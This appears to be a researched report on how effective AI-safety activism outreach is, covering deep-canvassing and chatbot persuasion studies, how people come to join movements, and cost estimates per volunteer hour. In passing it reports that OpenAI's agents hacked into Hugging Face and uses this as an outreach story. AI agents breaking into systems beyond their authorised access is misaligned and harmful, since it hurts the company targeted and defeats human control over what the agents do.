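A deep canvass usually contains several stories. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, separated three kinds. In analogic perspective-taking, canvassers ask voters to recall a time in their own lives that resembles what the group under discussion goes through. In vicarious perspective-giving, canvassers ask voters to describe the experiences of someone they know in that group. In perspective-getting, voters hear about the experiences of someone in the group.

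In three field studies, Kalla and Broockman left out the two prompts that ask the voter for a story. The conversations worked just as well without them, and hearing a group member's story was enough to reduce prejudice durably. A survey experiment gave similar results.

This is a little surprising, because when Dave Fleischer's canvassers phoned voters months later, the voters remembered their own stories and not his. A person can apparently remember one part of a conversation and change their mind because of another. It also means volunteers should be careful about judging a conversation by how much the other person opened up. A stranger who spends eight minutes describing their redundancy has had a memorable conversation, but the volunteer may have said very little that could persuade them.

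A story can persuade even when it is about someone other than the teller. The canvassers in the listening experiment told a story about an undocumented immigrant, and in the doorstep trials, canvassers outside the affected group did about as well as members of it. The teller may not need to resemble the listener either. In *The story vs the storyteller*, patients rated short videos of other patients talking about cutting down on opioids. They rated clips as more persuasive when they found them engaging, but sharing the speaker's age or gender made no significant difference. The study measured only opinions about persuasiveness, and it didn't randomise engagement. Still, a 20-year-old student probably needn't worry about the age gap when talking to a pensioner.

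*Stories in Action* gives two reasons why stories persuade. The first is that people resist messages that seem to pressure them, and a good plot can present an argument without making them feel targeted. A meta-analysis of many studies found that stories reduced counterarguing more than other persuasive messages did. The second reason is that stories show how one event causes another, and people use these causal links to make sense of the world. This is especially relevant to AI extinction risk, because many people can't picture how a computer program could kill anyone.

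### Chatbots as canvassers

Researchers have difficulty isolating the effect of one habit in human canvassers because changing it can change others. A canvasser told to listen well may also smile more, talk less and skip an argument. With a chatbot, researchers can run thousands of conversations and change only one of its instructions. A chatbot also has no face or voice, so it can help show whether persuasion depends on them.

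In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to an AI-led conversation about immigration or a similarly structured one about smartphones. Immediately afterwards, those who discussed immigration were less prejudiced (d = −0.12) and more supportive of policies that help immigrants (d = 0.14). Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, their prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

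The initial effects are slightly larger than the 0.08 that human canvassers achieved at the door, but the two aren't directly comparable because the doorstep figure includes people who refused to talk and comes from later surveys. Still, a program seems to have had a similar effect without a canvasser, which makes it less likely that the canvasser's presence is what changes people's minds.

Costello and colleagues also used an AI model to help analyse the transcripts. Attitudes changed most when the chatbot asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the chatbot then told them a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict a change. This agrees with the experiments on human canvassers, but Costello and colleagues didn't randomise who heard a story. People who readily admit to having no experience of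 a subject may be easier to persuade about it, whatever the chatbot says next.

A chatbot that argued for transgender rights had less durable effects. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) first gave participants a questionnaire about their moral values. The chatbot then tailored its case to the answers, for example by emphasising equal treatment to people who cared most about fairness. It followed steps modelled on a deep canvass and exchanged about six messages with each person. The researchers randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to this conversation or to none.

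| Outcome | Gain immediately afterwards | Gain a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Support for transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Willingness to act (standard deviations) | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Warmth towards transgender people (0–100 scale) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |

These estimates adjust most thoroughly for people who dropped out. After a week, none of the three gains was statistically significant. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains diminished. The decline is clearest for willingness to act. The estimate for support hardly changed, but it became much less certain (95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.20) because only 1,155 people answered the second survey.

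Willingness to act meant things like signing a petition or raising the subject with friends. If this willingness nearly disappears within a week, a volunteer who wants a signature should have the petition on the table instead of sending a link later. Part of the initial gain may not have been real, because the chatbot was instructed to suggest action towards the end of the conversation, so participants knew which answer was expected when they took the survey.

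Dropouts weaken the study further. During the first session, 12.2% of people assigned to the chatbot left, compared with 1.5% of those who went straight to the final questions. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with a scripted chatbot that sent people information and other people's stories over social media. The estimated effect on prejudice against transgender people was positive after adjustments, but the range of possible effects included zero once the researchers allowed for the uneven dropout. People who leave a conversation about transgender rights may well be the ones it irritated. Volunteers also lose these people without learning what they thought.

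### A conversation or a single message

The transgender-rights study had no group that received a standard argument, so it can't show whether tailoring the argument helped. Argyle, Busby and colleagues made that comparison in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In May 2024 they recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment about immigration and 1,819 for one about how schools teach controversial subjects. An AI model then argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways, except in the control groups, which received no persuasion.

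One group read a single generic message. A second group read a message that the model had tailored to their background and political views. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the model gave arguments and responded to their replies. The fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The researchers predicted that the generic message would do worst and the motivational interview best.

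The treatments generally changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the scale, but their effects did not follow the predicted order. The generic message, the tailored message and the conversation with arguments did about equally well. The motivational interview was often the least effective, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. In the motivational interviews, the model offered no information or arguments of its own and worked with whatever the participant brought up. Like the listening experiment, this suggests that people need to hear something new to change their minds, even when someone draws them out skilfully.

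Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points between treatments. Since the whole effect was only 2.5 to 4 points, the experiment might have missed it if a conversation were a quarter more persuasive than a generic message. They also measured attitudes immediately afterward, and they warn that meeting face to face may involve social pressures and bonds that a text chat doesn't.

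Participants received $3 to complete a survey that included the message, so nearly all of them probably read at least some of it. In Hennessy's leafleting experiment, by contrast, more than half of the people who had taken a leaflet later said they had never received one. The survey results therefore do not show that a leaflet is as good as a conversation. The main advantage of talking to someone in the street may be that they hear the argument at all. If so, a volunteer with a clear two-minute explanation loses little by not tailoring it to the listener's age or politics.

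The result also gives PauseAI some reason for optimism. A few paragraphs of argument moved the average view, even though every participant started on the other side of the issue. Most passers-by already worry somewhat about AI, so a volunteer rarely faces that much resistance, though it is harder to increase the worry of someone who is already very concerned.

### What professional canvassers achieve

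*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers received £140 an hour and a week's notice of the political issues, and had typed conversations with strangers that lasted about 14 minutes.

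The canvassers increased agreement with their side by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.5), relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. This is the average movement along the scale, not the percentage of people who switched sides. Ordinary members of the public with no preparation, paid £12 an hour, increased agreement by 4.7 points. The two groups were in separate studies, but a beginner seems to achieve about two-thirds of what a very experienced professional does.

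Neither figure predicts how well a street table would work. Canvassers normally work face to face, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. But the people they talked to had volunteered for a paid study and had little reason to walk away.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of all the human persuaders combined had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.9). The canvassers had also persuaded people to give an average of 6.6 pence more from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Even a very persuasive conversation may therefore have almost no effect months later unless something reinforces it.

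### Why the evidence on facts and stories conflicts

On immigration, stories appear to persuade people more than arguments do, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

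The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and beat the professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers limited the AI to a human debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and its effect fell by 4.2 points. This suggests that the number of claims matters, but shorter messages also leave less room for everything else. The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation, because champion debaters who had trained with the AI were just as persuasive as the slowed-down AI with fewer than five claims per conversation, a figure inferred from the reported increase.

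At the follow-up several months later, the conversations with AI, which contained the most facts, had kept 14% of their initial effect, compared with 5% for the human conversations. This does not support the idea that facts work at first and then fade, while stories last.

A more likely explanation is that the experiments covered different kinds of issue. A story about an immigrant can change how people feel about immigrants, while a list of statistics gives them little reason to feel warmer. The other research used ten British policies that elite debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well, which probably favoured facts. How the method was chosen may matter too. Santoro and colleagues decided at random who told a story, whereas persuaders choosing for themselves would tend to tell a story if they had a good one and use facts if they didn't.

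Volunteers who cite facts risk spreading errors unnoticed, which is mostly not a risk with stories. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which conversations contained falsehoods. Strangers will seldom doubt a volunteer who exaggerates how many scientists expect extinction, so the group has to check its own claims. This makes the *AI Outreach Playbook*'s ban on improvised statistics sensible.

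### Talking about a danger with no victims yet

The strongest evidence that stories persuade people doesn't transfer easily to conversations about AI extinction risk. A campaigner for immigrants can describe a person whom a policy has hurt, but AI extinction has no victims yet and no group of people whom the listener could come to view more favorably.

Supporting a pause in AI development is more like supporting the policies in the text experiments than like giving up a prejudice, in that most people have no dislike of a group to overcome. They need to believe some claims about what AI systems can do, how little control companies have over them, and whether a pause could work. So a short explanation with a few accurate facts is probably a better use of two minutes than an attempt to recreate a deep canvass.

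A story could still make the explanation easier to follow. The summer's hacking incident is the obvious choice, because it has a sequence of causes that a stranger can retell and is a counterexample to the belief that AI can do only what it's programmed to do. It has no sympathetic victim, so it probably won't work the way the immigrant's story does, but it shows how harm could happen without anyone intending it.

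The story of the researcher who resigned from Anthropic could supply a human character, and it conveys expert concern because the researcher knew the technology and gave up a job over it. Volunteers can also describe how they came to worry. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* is about winning an opponent's respect, which isn't the same as winning agreement. A sceptic may find the volunteer reasonable and still consider extinction absurd. That would at least reduce the danger, which worried Thane, that people will dismiss the subject as a fringe group's obsession.

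Stories about immigrants worked when the person in the story would benefit from the policy under discussion. A volunteer discussing extinction risk loses that connection by borrowing a story from another AI issue. For example, the families of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have stories as painful as any told in deep canvassing, but these mainly support rules to protect children from chatbots.

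Volunteers can usually also cite expert opinion. The small doorstep study about climate change suggests that hearing how widely scientists agree can shift beliefs. Experts agree much less about AI extinction risk. Many prominent researchers signed the 2023 statement, but the median AI expert in the forecasting tournament thought extinction by 2100 unlikely. A volunteer can truthfully say that many leading researchers take the danger seriously, but not that scientists agree extinction is likely. The climate study does not show how persuasive the weaker, accurate claim is.

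## Studies of how people join a movement

AI safety groups have far more sympathisers than members, so outreach that changes no opinions may still be useful if it recruits some of the sympathisers. Nearly half of Americans would choose a pause in AI development over carrying on, yet even the more established groups are small. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, an organiser counted about 20 volunteers who spend more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who will fairly reliably turn up when asked. The organiser gave the group about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers (people who give five hours a month) before AI transforms society, or around 50% with ten staff.

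Sociologists have studied recruitment since at least the 1960s, often in new religions. Joining one usually takes more commitment than joining PauseAI, but missionaries who knock on doors, like volunteers who hand out leaflets, have to win over strangers.

### Friends, strangers and missionaries

Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, found that most movements, religious or not, recruited through members' friends and families. Earlier research had explained who joined mainly by people's psychology and motives. The exception to the pattern was the Hare Krishnas, whose members had to cut ties with outsiders and so had no outside friends to invite. Later studies have found the general pattern so often that Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, calls it about as close to a law as the social sciences have, at least for successful religious groups.

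An early study of the Moonies by John Lofland and Rodney Stark found that the people who eventually joined tended to have more ties to members than to outsiders. Lofland and Stark concluded that converts were mostly bringing their religious behaviour into line with that of their friends and family. If AI safety groups work the same way, some people will join because of their friends and become convinced of the danger afterwards.

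The best-known comparison of friends with strangers also dates from 1980. Stark and William Bainbridge used data on all the Mormon missionaries in Washington State in 1976 and 1977, according to Everton (2013), and compared how often different kinds of first contact led someone to join the church. Later writers usually quote the lowest and highest rates. About one in 1,000 cold calls (visits to strangers without an introduction) eventually led to a conversion. When people first met the missionaries in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half converted.

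The 500-fold difference overstates how much more persuasive a friend is than a stranger. Someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably interested already, and the success rate for these meetings leaves out everyone who turned down the invitation. Suppose Mormons bring up their faith with 1,000 friends, 20 agree to a meeting, and 10 of those join. The success rate is 50% among the people who came to a meeting but 1% among all the friends, which is still ten times the rate for cold calls.

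Recruiting people through introductions also takes more work than knocking on doors. *Networks and Religion Ties That Bind* (2014) describes written advice to Mormons to play down or avoid religion while forming ties with other people, and to reveal their faith only later. Stark and Bainbridge concluded that ordinary members did more of the church's recruiting than missionaries did. An AI safety group that copied this advice would be asking volunteers to make friends under a pretext. Telling existing friends about the group is quicker and more honest, though most people have a limited number of friends to tell.

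### Movements that reached beyond their friends

Many studies report only the share of members who came through someone they knew. Everton cites a figure of 83% from Marc Sageman's study of people who joined the global jihadist movement. Stark and Wang found that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first encountered Christianity through someone they knew, counting neighbours and acquaintances as well as family. But these figures cover only people who joined. Measuring how much a personal tie matters would also require knowing how many people with a friend in the movement stayed out of it. Friends also tend to resemble each other, so someone with three friends in PauseAI may have been worried about AI before any of them mentioned it.

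Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, examined data on a variety of new religions and found that social networks were not always the main way converts first met the group. The main route also changed as a movement developed. Lewis thinks researchers tend to miss this because they usually study a group at a single point in time. An AI safety group that grew through friends in 2024 could be growing another way by 2026.

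Some sociologists of religion expect people with few social ties to be easier to recruit. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* contrasts this view with the one that stresses existing networks. First-year students may be such people, because many have just left their friends behind and have free evenings. That could be one reason EA Wellington's stall had a far higher sign-up rate than the missionaries' one in 1,000, though leaving an email address is also a much smaller step than changing religion.

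The early history of Mormonism shows how one new contact can lead to many others. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, recounts that six men founded the church in April 1830, and that most of the first people to join them were relatives and close friends. By September there were 62 members. Later that year, four missionaries on their way to Missouri stopped in Ohio and converted a preacher, Sidney Rigdon, who recruited more than a hundred members of his own congregation. One of the missionaries, Parley Pratt, already knew Rigdon, so even this contact wasn't entirely between strangers. By the end of December the church had 280 members.

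Most of Rigdon's congregation presumably joined because of Rigdon, whom they knew well, but he joined because of visitors from outside their circle. Everton describes a similar pattern in the job market, where the sociologist Mark Granovetter found that people were much more likely to have got their job through a weak tie, such as an acquaintance, than through a close friend. Close friends mostly know the same people. A volunteer at a table who meets one well-connected student may, through that student, reach a hall of residence that no member of the group has visited.

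Mormon missionaries also won many converts in Britain, where they began preaching in the mill town of Preston in 1837 and baptised several hundred people by the end of the year. By 1850 Britain had 30,747 Mormons, about 60% of the world total. Stark attributes this to desperate poverty, resentment of churches that charged rent for pews, and the prospect of emigrating to America with the church's help. Friends and relatives of the first converts must account for part of the growth. But the same missionaries might have found few converts in a more contented country, and AI safety volunteers may similarly owe much of their success to the news.

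### Nearly 200 marchers in San Francisco

In March 2026 nearly 200 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, then marched to OpenAI and xAI, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. One of the speakers, who wrote *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, thought virtually everyone was there because of a personal connection to someone else who was going, despite all the work people had put into leafleting and promotion. The speaker compared this to finding an audience for a band at the local bar, where hardly anyone comes because of the posters and the first audience is whichever friends, and friends of friends, the band can persuade to come.

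This fits the sociological studies, but it is one person's impression, and the speaker doesn't mention asking the marchers how they had heard about the protest. About fifty marchers went on to a park afterwards. People who knew other marchers were probably more likely to go, and someone who had come alone after reading a leaflet could easily have gone home without meeting the speaker.

A survey of the marchers could also mislead. Suppose a woman takes a leaflet, decides to go and brings three friends. If an organiser asks all four why they came, three will name a friend, although none of them would have come without the leaflet. The survey could also overstate the effect of leafleting, because someone who was going anyway may pick up a leaflet and mention it on the form.

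Personal ties can also begin at a recruitment table. If a volunteer talks to a student at a club fair in September, sees her at two meetings and invites her to a protest in March, the student will truthfully say that she came because of someone she knew.

The speaker also thought that most of the marchers already believed AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone, but had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, such as PauseAI's. The speaker wasn't sure why they came this time, but guessed that timing and branding had helped. If the speaker is right about who marched, the march succeeded by recruiting people who were already convinced rather than by persuading people.

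### The week of 681 sign-ups

By contrast, PauseAI's figures from the summer and autumn of 2026 suggest that large numbers of people come forward because of the news. The figures come from a Guardian report that the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted. Volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That was roughly 14 times the weekly number before the hack.

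News is the obvious explanation. The Guardian also interviewed Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action. She joined another group, Pull the Plug, after becoming more and more alarmed over the summer, first by the hacking and then by Coxon's warning. But the protests PauseAI organised in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week as the warning may have brought in some of the 681. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, point out that organisations and the mass media help to mobilise people, although most scholars now treat mobilisation as happening mainly through personal networks.

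News may also make leaflets work better. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told the Guardian that leafleting outside Brixton tube station in London was the easiest the group had ever done, and that someone came over to talk every few minutes.

If so, nobody can divide the sign-ups neatly between news and outreach. The figures below are invented to show the problem.

| | Sign-ups without outreach | Sign-ups with outreach |
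|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 40 | 50 |
| Week of alarming news | 500 | 680 |

In this example, outreach adds 10 sign-ups in a quiet week and 180 in a week of alarming news. PauseAI would see only the right-hand column, because its volunteers were active in both weeks, and might credit the news with the whole rise of 630. Without outreach, the news would have added only 460, so the other 170 sign-ups needed both the news and the outreach. The real share that needed both could just as easily be close to zero, if almost everyone who signed up had read about Coxon and then searched for a group to join. PauseAI UK counts on people doing this, and regards its name recognition and prominence in search results as crucial.

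Signing up is also only the first step towards volunteering. For a protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, one person who looked at PauseAI UK's figures recalled that more than 100 people had signed up and about 75 had come. The group's later London marches don't show whether the surge in sign-ups increased turnout, since Yeni Şafak reports more than 300 marchers in February but says only that "hundreds" joined the autumn march. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI.

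None of these groups appears to publish a count of how its members first heard of it. A sign-up form could ask where people first came across the group and, separately, what made them join that day. The answers would still undercount leaflets, because people often forget receiving one, as Hennessy found. A web address or QR code printed only on the leaflets would count some of them but miss anyone who searched for the group's name instead.

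### Who stays

Someone who joins at a table usually arrives without friends in the group, and research suggests that such members are more likely to leave. Stark and Bainbridge studied a religious group that expected the world to end soon and had formed mostly among relatives. It lost 14% of the leaders' close relatives, 25% of people related to those relatives, such as in-laws, and about two-thirds of members with no family in the group. The leaders' relatives may have been more convinced from the start, which could explain part of the difference. But Popielarz and McPherson found that voluntary organisations in general also lose members at the edge of the group faster than members at its core. People at the edge have fewer ties inside the group and more outside it, so other groups are more likely to compete for their time.

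Recruits from the street therefore probably need someone to introduce them to other members soon after they sign up. PauseAI UK credits its social events with keeping people active for months and years. Introductions are harder to arrange when many people join at once. Stark notes that by the 1990s the heads of Mormon missions in many countries were trying to limit conversions, so that people who knew little about the faith wouldn't overwhelm local congregations.

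One software developer joined PauseAI and became committed to it through several kinds of contact. The developer followed AI extinction risk through podcasts in 2025. In January 2026, the developer found a recorded talk from a PauseAI conference and joined the group's online chat. In February, the developer went to the group's next conference, in Brussels, and for the first time met people in person who shared the same fear. By March, the developer had quit work to volunteer full time. No friend led the developer to the group, but meeting other members seems to have made the developer a committed member.

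### Effects on the volunteers

Volunteers may benefit from outreach even if passers-by don't. They meet one another and learn which explanations confuse people. Some become less afraid of talking to strangers, as Nathan Metzger did the first time he handed out leaflets. Emma told the Guardian that she wanted to show others that they didn't have to feel powerless about AI. She was describing the disruption of an industry dinner, but handing out leaflets may offer some of the same relief. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, said that many volunteers had suddenly decided to give much more of their time after the year's alarming news.

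Practice probably makes volunteers more persuasive. Experienced canvassers did better than beginners in the deep canvassing trials and in the typed conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. But experience was not randomly assigned in either comparison, and people who canvass for years may have been good at it from the start.

Most volunteers who tell their stories are people who carried on. Someone who hated the first afternoon and never returned is unlikely to appear in PauseAI's guide, so we can't tell from those stories whether outreach builds commitment or burns people out. No study seems to have followed AI safety volunteers to find out. An Australian volunteer described spending about six hours on a first email to a politician, then leaving the first meeting with a politician's staffer "confused and demoralised". The volunteer stayed, and the group now shares sample emails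 and offers newcomers an experienced companion for their first meeting. Melanie Mitchell, the North Carolina canvasser, was paid even for her worst days at the door, which gave her more reason to go back than an unpaid volunteer has after a similar day.

An organiser could list everyone who comes to a first leafleting session and record whether they are still active three months later. If half of them stop coming, leafleting could be losing the movement more people than it recruits. Some would have left anyway, so the organiser could randomly offer half of the newcomers leafleting first and the other half an indoor task, then compare how many in each group stay.

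Very committed volunteers present another problem. Miller has suspended his doctoral studies at Oxford to run PauseAI UK, and the software developer gave up a job. They can do far more for the movement this way, but they may come to spend most of their time with people who already agree with them. Everton notes that people in close-knit groups are more likely to conform, partly because they don't want to lose their friends. Such volunteers may find it harder to admit that a favourite method isn't working. Judging by the Hare Krishnas' experience, volunteers who lose touch with their other friends will also have fewer people to invite.

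## An estimate per volunteer hour and a trial that could test it

Nobody has counted how many people an hour of outreach about AI extinction risk changes. Volunteers can still make a rough estimate from trials of outreach about meat, immigration and elections, if those results carry over to AI risk.

### Whether results from other causes carry over

The effect of 0.08 from the deep canvassing trials may not apply to AI, mainly because AI extinction is a forecast, not a prejudice or a habit, and has no victims whose story a volunteer could tell. Using that figure in an estimate about AI means assuming that something else will work as well as an immigrant's story did.

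There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. Opinions on a pause in AI development are less settled than opinions on abortion, and signing a petition is easier than giving up meat.

But unsettled opinions can also move back once people hear the other side. Volunteers have less training than the canvassers in the best trials, and most passers-by already worry about AI, which leaves fewer people to persuade, though more to recruit. Outreach about AI probably changes opinions on the day at least as much as canvassing on other issues does, but less of that change probably lasts.

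The number of leaflets a person can hand out in an hour depends a lot on the crowd and the weather, so a vegan group's count is a fair guide. Effects on opinion are harder to predict from other studies, even when going from a survey to the real world with the same message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Since specialists disagreed by a factor of 60 about a familiar format, an estimate for leaflets about AI needs a range at least as wide.

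### People changed per hour

A simple model multiplies four numbers:

people changed per hour = contacts per hour × share who read or engage × effect × share of the effect that persists

The effect here is the percentage-point rise in the share of readers or listeners who hold some view, such as support for a pause. Persistence is measured after a month.

In the tables below, "borrowed" means a number comes from another cause or another kind of message, and "assumed" means it is a guess. None of the inputs has been measured for outreach about AI extinction risk. The first table is for one volunteer handing out leaflets for two hours.

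| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets taken per hour | 50 (assumed) | 100 (borrowed) | 200 (borrowed) |
| Share who read the leaflet | 10% (assumed) | 25% (borrowed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Effect on readers, in points | 0.5 (assumed) | 2 (borrowed) | 5 (assumed) |
| Share left after a month | 10% (assumed) | 40% (borrowed) | 75% (borrowed) |
| **People changed in two hours** | **0.005** | **0.4** | **7.5** |

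The low figure for leaflets fits PauseAI's advice to bring at least 100 and stay for a couple of hours. The middle figure is the rate Haile and colleagues used in their cost calculation. The high figure is based on Greig's description of four people who gave away 846 vegan leaflets an hour, or about 212 each, outside a college library in Philadelphia in the rain. Leafleters at a music festival gave out about 369 each, and around 90% of the people they approached took one. But they were offering teenagers a "message from the bands", which an AI safety group can't do. On a shopping street in Miami Beach, about half of the people approached accepted a leaflet.

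The 25% is roughly the share of Hennessy's leaflet recipients who could later pick out the cover. An effect of 2 points on a quarter of recipients is an average of half a point per leaflet handed out. That is close to the turnout estimate of one vote for every 189 leaflets, but it may be too high for a change of opinion.

The middle figure for persistence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose video and chatbot messages about university tuition for undocumented immigrants raised support by about 13 points at first and about 5 points five weeks later, so a little under 40% remained. The high figure comes from deep canvassing on immigration, whose effect fell from 0.11 to 0.08 in four and a half months. Applying the experts' 14% discount here as well would be a mistake, because much of that discount is for people who don't pay attention, and the model already leaves out those who don't read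 the leaflet.

In the middle case, the volunteer changes one person's view for every five hours of leafleting. The high estimate is 1,500 times the low one. Either extreme would require all four inputs to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, but a true figure ten times higher or lower than the middle estimate would not be surprising. The true figure could also be zero, since no trial of vegan leaflets has clearly shown an effect on what people eat.

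A table normally needs two people, so two hours there cost four volunteer hours.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stop per hour | 1 (borrowed) | 5 (assumed) | 15 (assumed) |
| Share who stay to talk | 30% (assumed) | 70% (borrowed) | 90% (assumed) |
| Effect on them, in points | 1 (assumed) | 4 (borrowed) | 10 (borrowed) |
| Share left after a month | 10% (assumed) | 40% (borrowed) | 75% (borrowed) |
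| **People changed in two hours** | **0.0006** | **0.11** | **2.0** |

According to Greig, a volunteer in Miami Beach estimated that 2 to 10 people a night stop to ask questions at a three-person vegan booth, or roughly one or two an hour, depending on the length of the night. The high figure of 15 is closer to what Joseph Miller described outside Brixton station, where someone came over every few minutes, though this was his impression and not a count. About 70% of the people whom deep canvassers reached in the immigration trial finished the conversation. The middle effect is within the range for phone calls and canvassing on ballot measures, and the high effect is the Miami trial's one person in ten.

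The effect has to be averaged over everyone who stays to talk, including those who already agreed. An observer at the Miami Beach booth saw four people stop to talk, two of whom were already vegetarian or vegan. If half the visitors to an AI table already favour a pause, a 4-point average effect means an 8-point effect on the rest.

In the middle case, leafleting changes about seven times as many people per volunteer hour as tabling. This ratio doesn't depend on how long the effects last, because both estimates use the same figures for that. A leafleter gets 25 readers an hour, while a volunteer at a table has fewer than two conversations. To match leafleting, a conversation would have to be about 14 times as persuasive as a leaflet that someone reads. A 50-minute lecture cut students' meat purchases by about six times the best estimate for a pamphlet. Leafleting does better than tabling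 unless its effect on readers is below about 0.3 points, which the trials in animal advocacy can't rule out.

### When recruits matter more

People who join need a separate term, because the model counts only changes of opinion:

active recruits per hour = contacts per hour × share who sign up × share of them who become active × share who wouldn't have joined anyway

At the middle rate, ten people stop at the table in a two-hour session. Suppose a quarter of them sign up, which was the rate at EA Wellington's stall. Assume also that one sign-up in 20 becomes an active volunteer, and that half of those volunteers would have found the group anyway. The table then brings in one additional active volunteer every 16 sessions. Leafleting would take 40 sessions to do the same, assuming that one recipient in 200 signs up and the other shares stay the same.

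Someone who gives five hours a month for a year contributes 60 hours. Spread over 16 tabling sessions, that is 3.75 hours per session, slightly less than the four hours volunteers spend on each one. Leafleting yields an hour and a half of volunteering for every two hours spent.

A recruit who spends all 60 hours leafleting at the middle rate changes 12 people's views. Recruits therefore add about 0.75 people per table session to the 0.11 persuaded directly, and 0.3 per leafleting session to the 0.4 persuaded directly. With these included, a table session can persuade more people than a leafleting session (about 0.86 compared with 0.7), if enough visitors leave an email address and someone follows up.

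This calculation does not hold if leafleting persuades nobody, because recruiting more leafleters then achieves nothing. Recruits would still be valuable if they did something else, such as meeting politicians. Sign-up rates also depend on the news, which can raise them far more than a better opening line would.

### Cost per person compared with advertising and video

Volunteers work for free, but they could spend their hours on something else. If their time is worth $15 an hour and leaflets cost 10 cents each, the middle leafleting session costs $50, or $125 for each person whose view is still changed a month later. At PauseAI's upper price of a dollar a leaflet, the cost per person would be $575. The table costs $60 in volunteers' time, or about $540 per person. None of these figures includes the value of recruits.

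Chen and colleagues estimate that campaign advertising costs about $100 per persuaded voter, which makes leafleting look competitive. They multiplied the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks by 1%, the most pessimistic answer from their experts, to get 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who see the advertisement. Political practitioners told them that 1,000 views cost about $50 during the 2024 election, so 2,000 cost $100. Using the median expert's answer of 14% lowers the cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, which makes leafleting look uncompetitive.

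Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the AI. Dividing $3.68 by a 5-point effect gives $74. Paying people to take part lowered the figure to $53, or $48 through a survey panel. But they didn't discount the chatbot's effect, although they acknowledge that survey participants may be easier to persuade. If they had kept only the median 14% of the effect for both methods, chatbots would cost between about $340 and $530 per person, and advertisements would be far cheaper. The discount for chatbots should probably be milder, since anyone who types a reply is giving the conversation some attention.

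Exposure costs even less online, although people can watch a video without changing their minds. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* estimates that paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar. If each leaflet reader spends a minute on it, the middle leafleting session buys one minute per dollar. Five-minute conversations at the table buy about 0.6. To match promoted video per dollar, a minute of conversation would need to be worth about 14 minutes of viewing. That is possible, since a promoted video may play with the sound off.

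Chen and Abramovitch estimate that good AI safety channels reach 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" minutes per dollar. They multiply viewing time by scores for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how much they themselves agree with that message. All three scores are matters of judgement, and some of the data may be wrong. One video maker replied that correct data would raise the score for his short videos from 18 to 389. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act, and the same objection applies to counting leaflets.

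### A trial that a local group could run

A university group could replace several of these guesses with measurements, ideally with help from a researcher who can get ethics committee approval. The design that Broockman and colleagues recommend for canvassing would suit a hall of residence.

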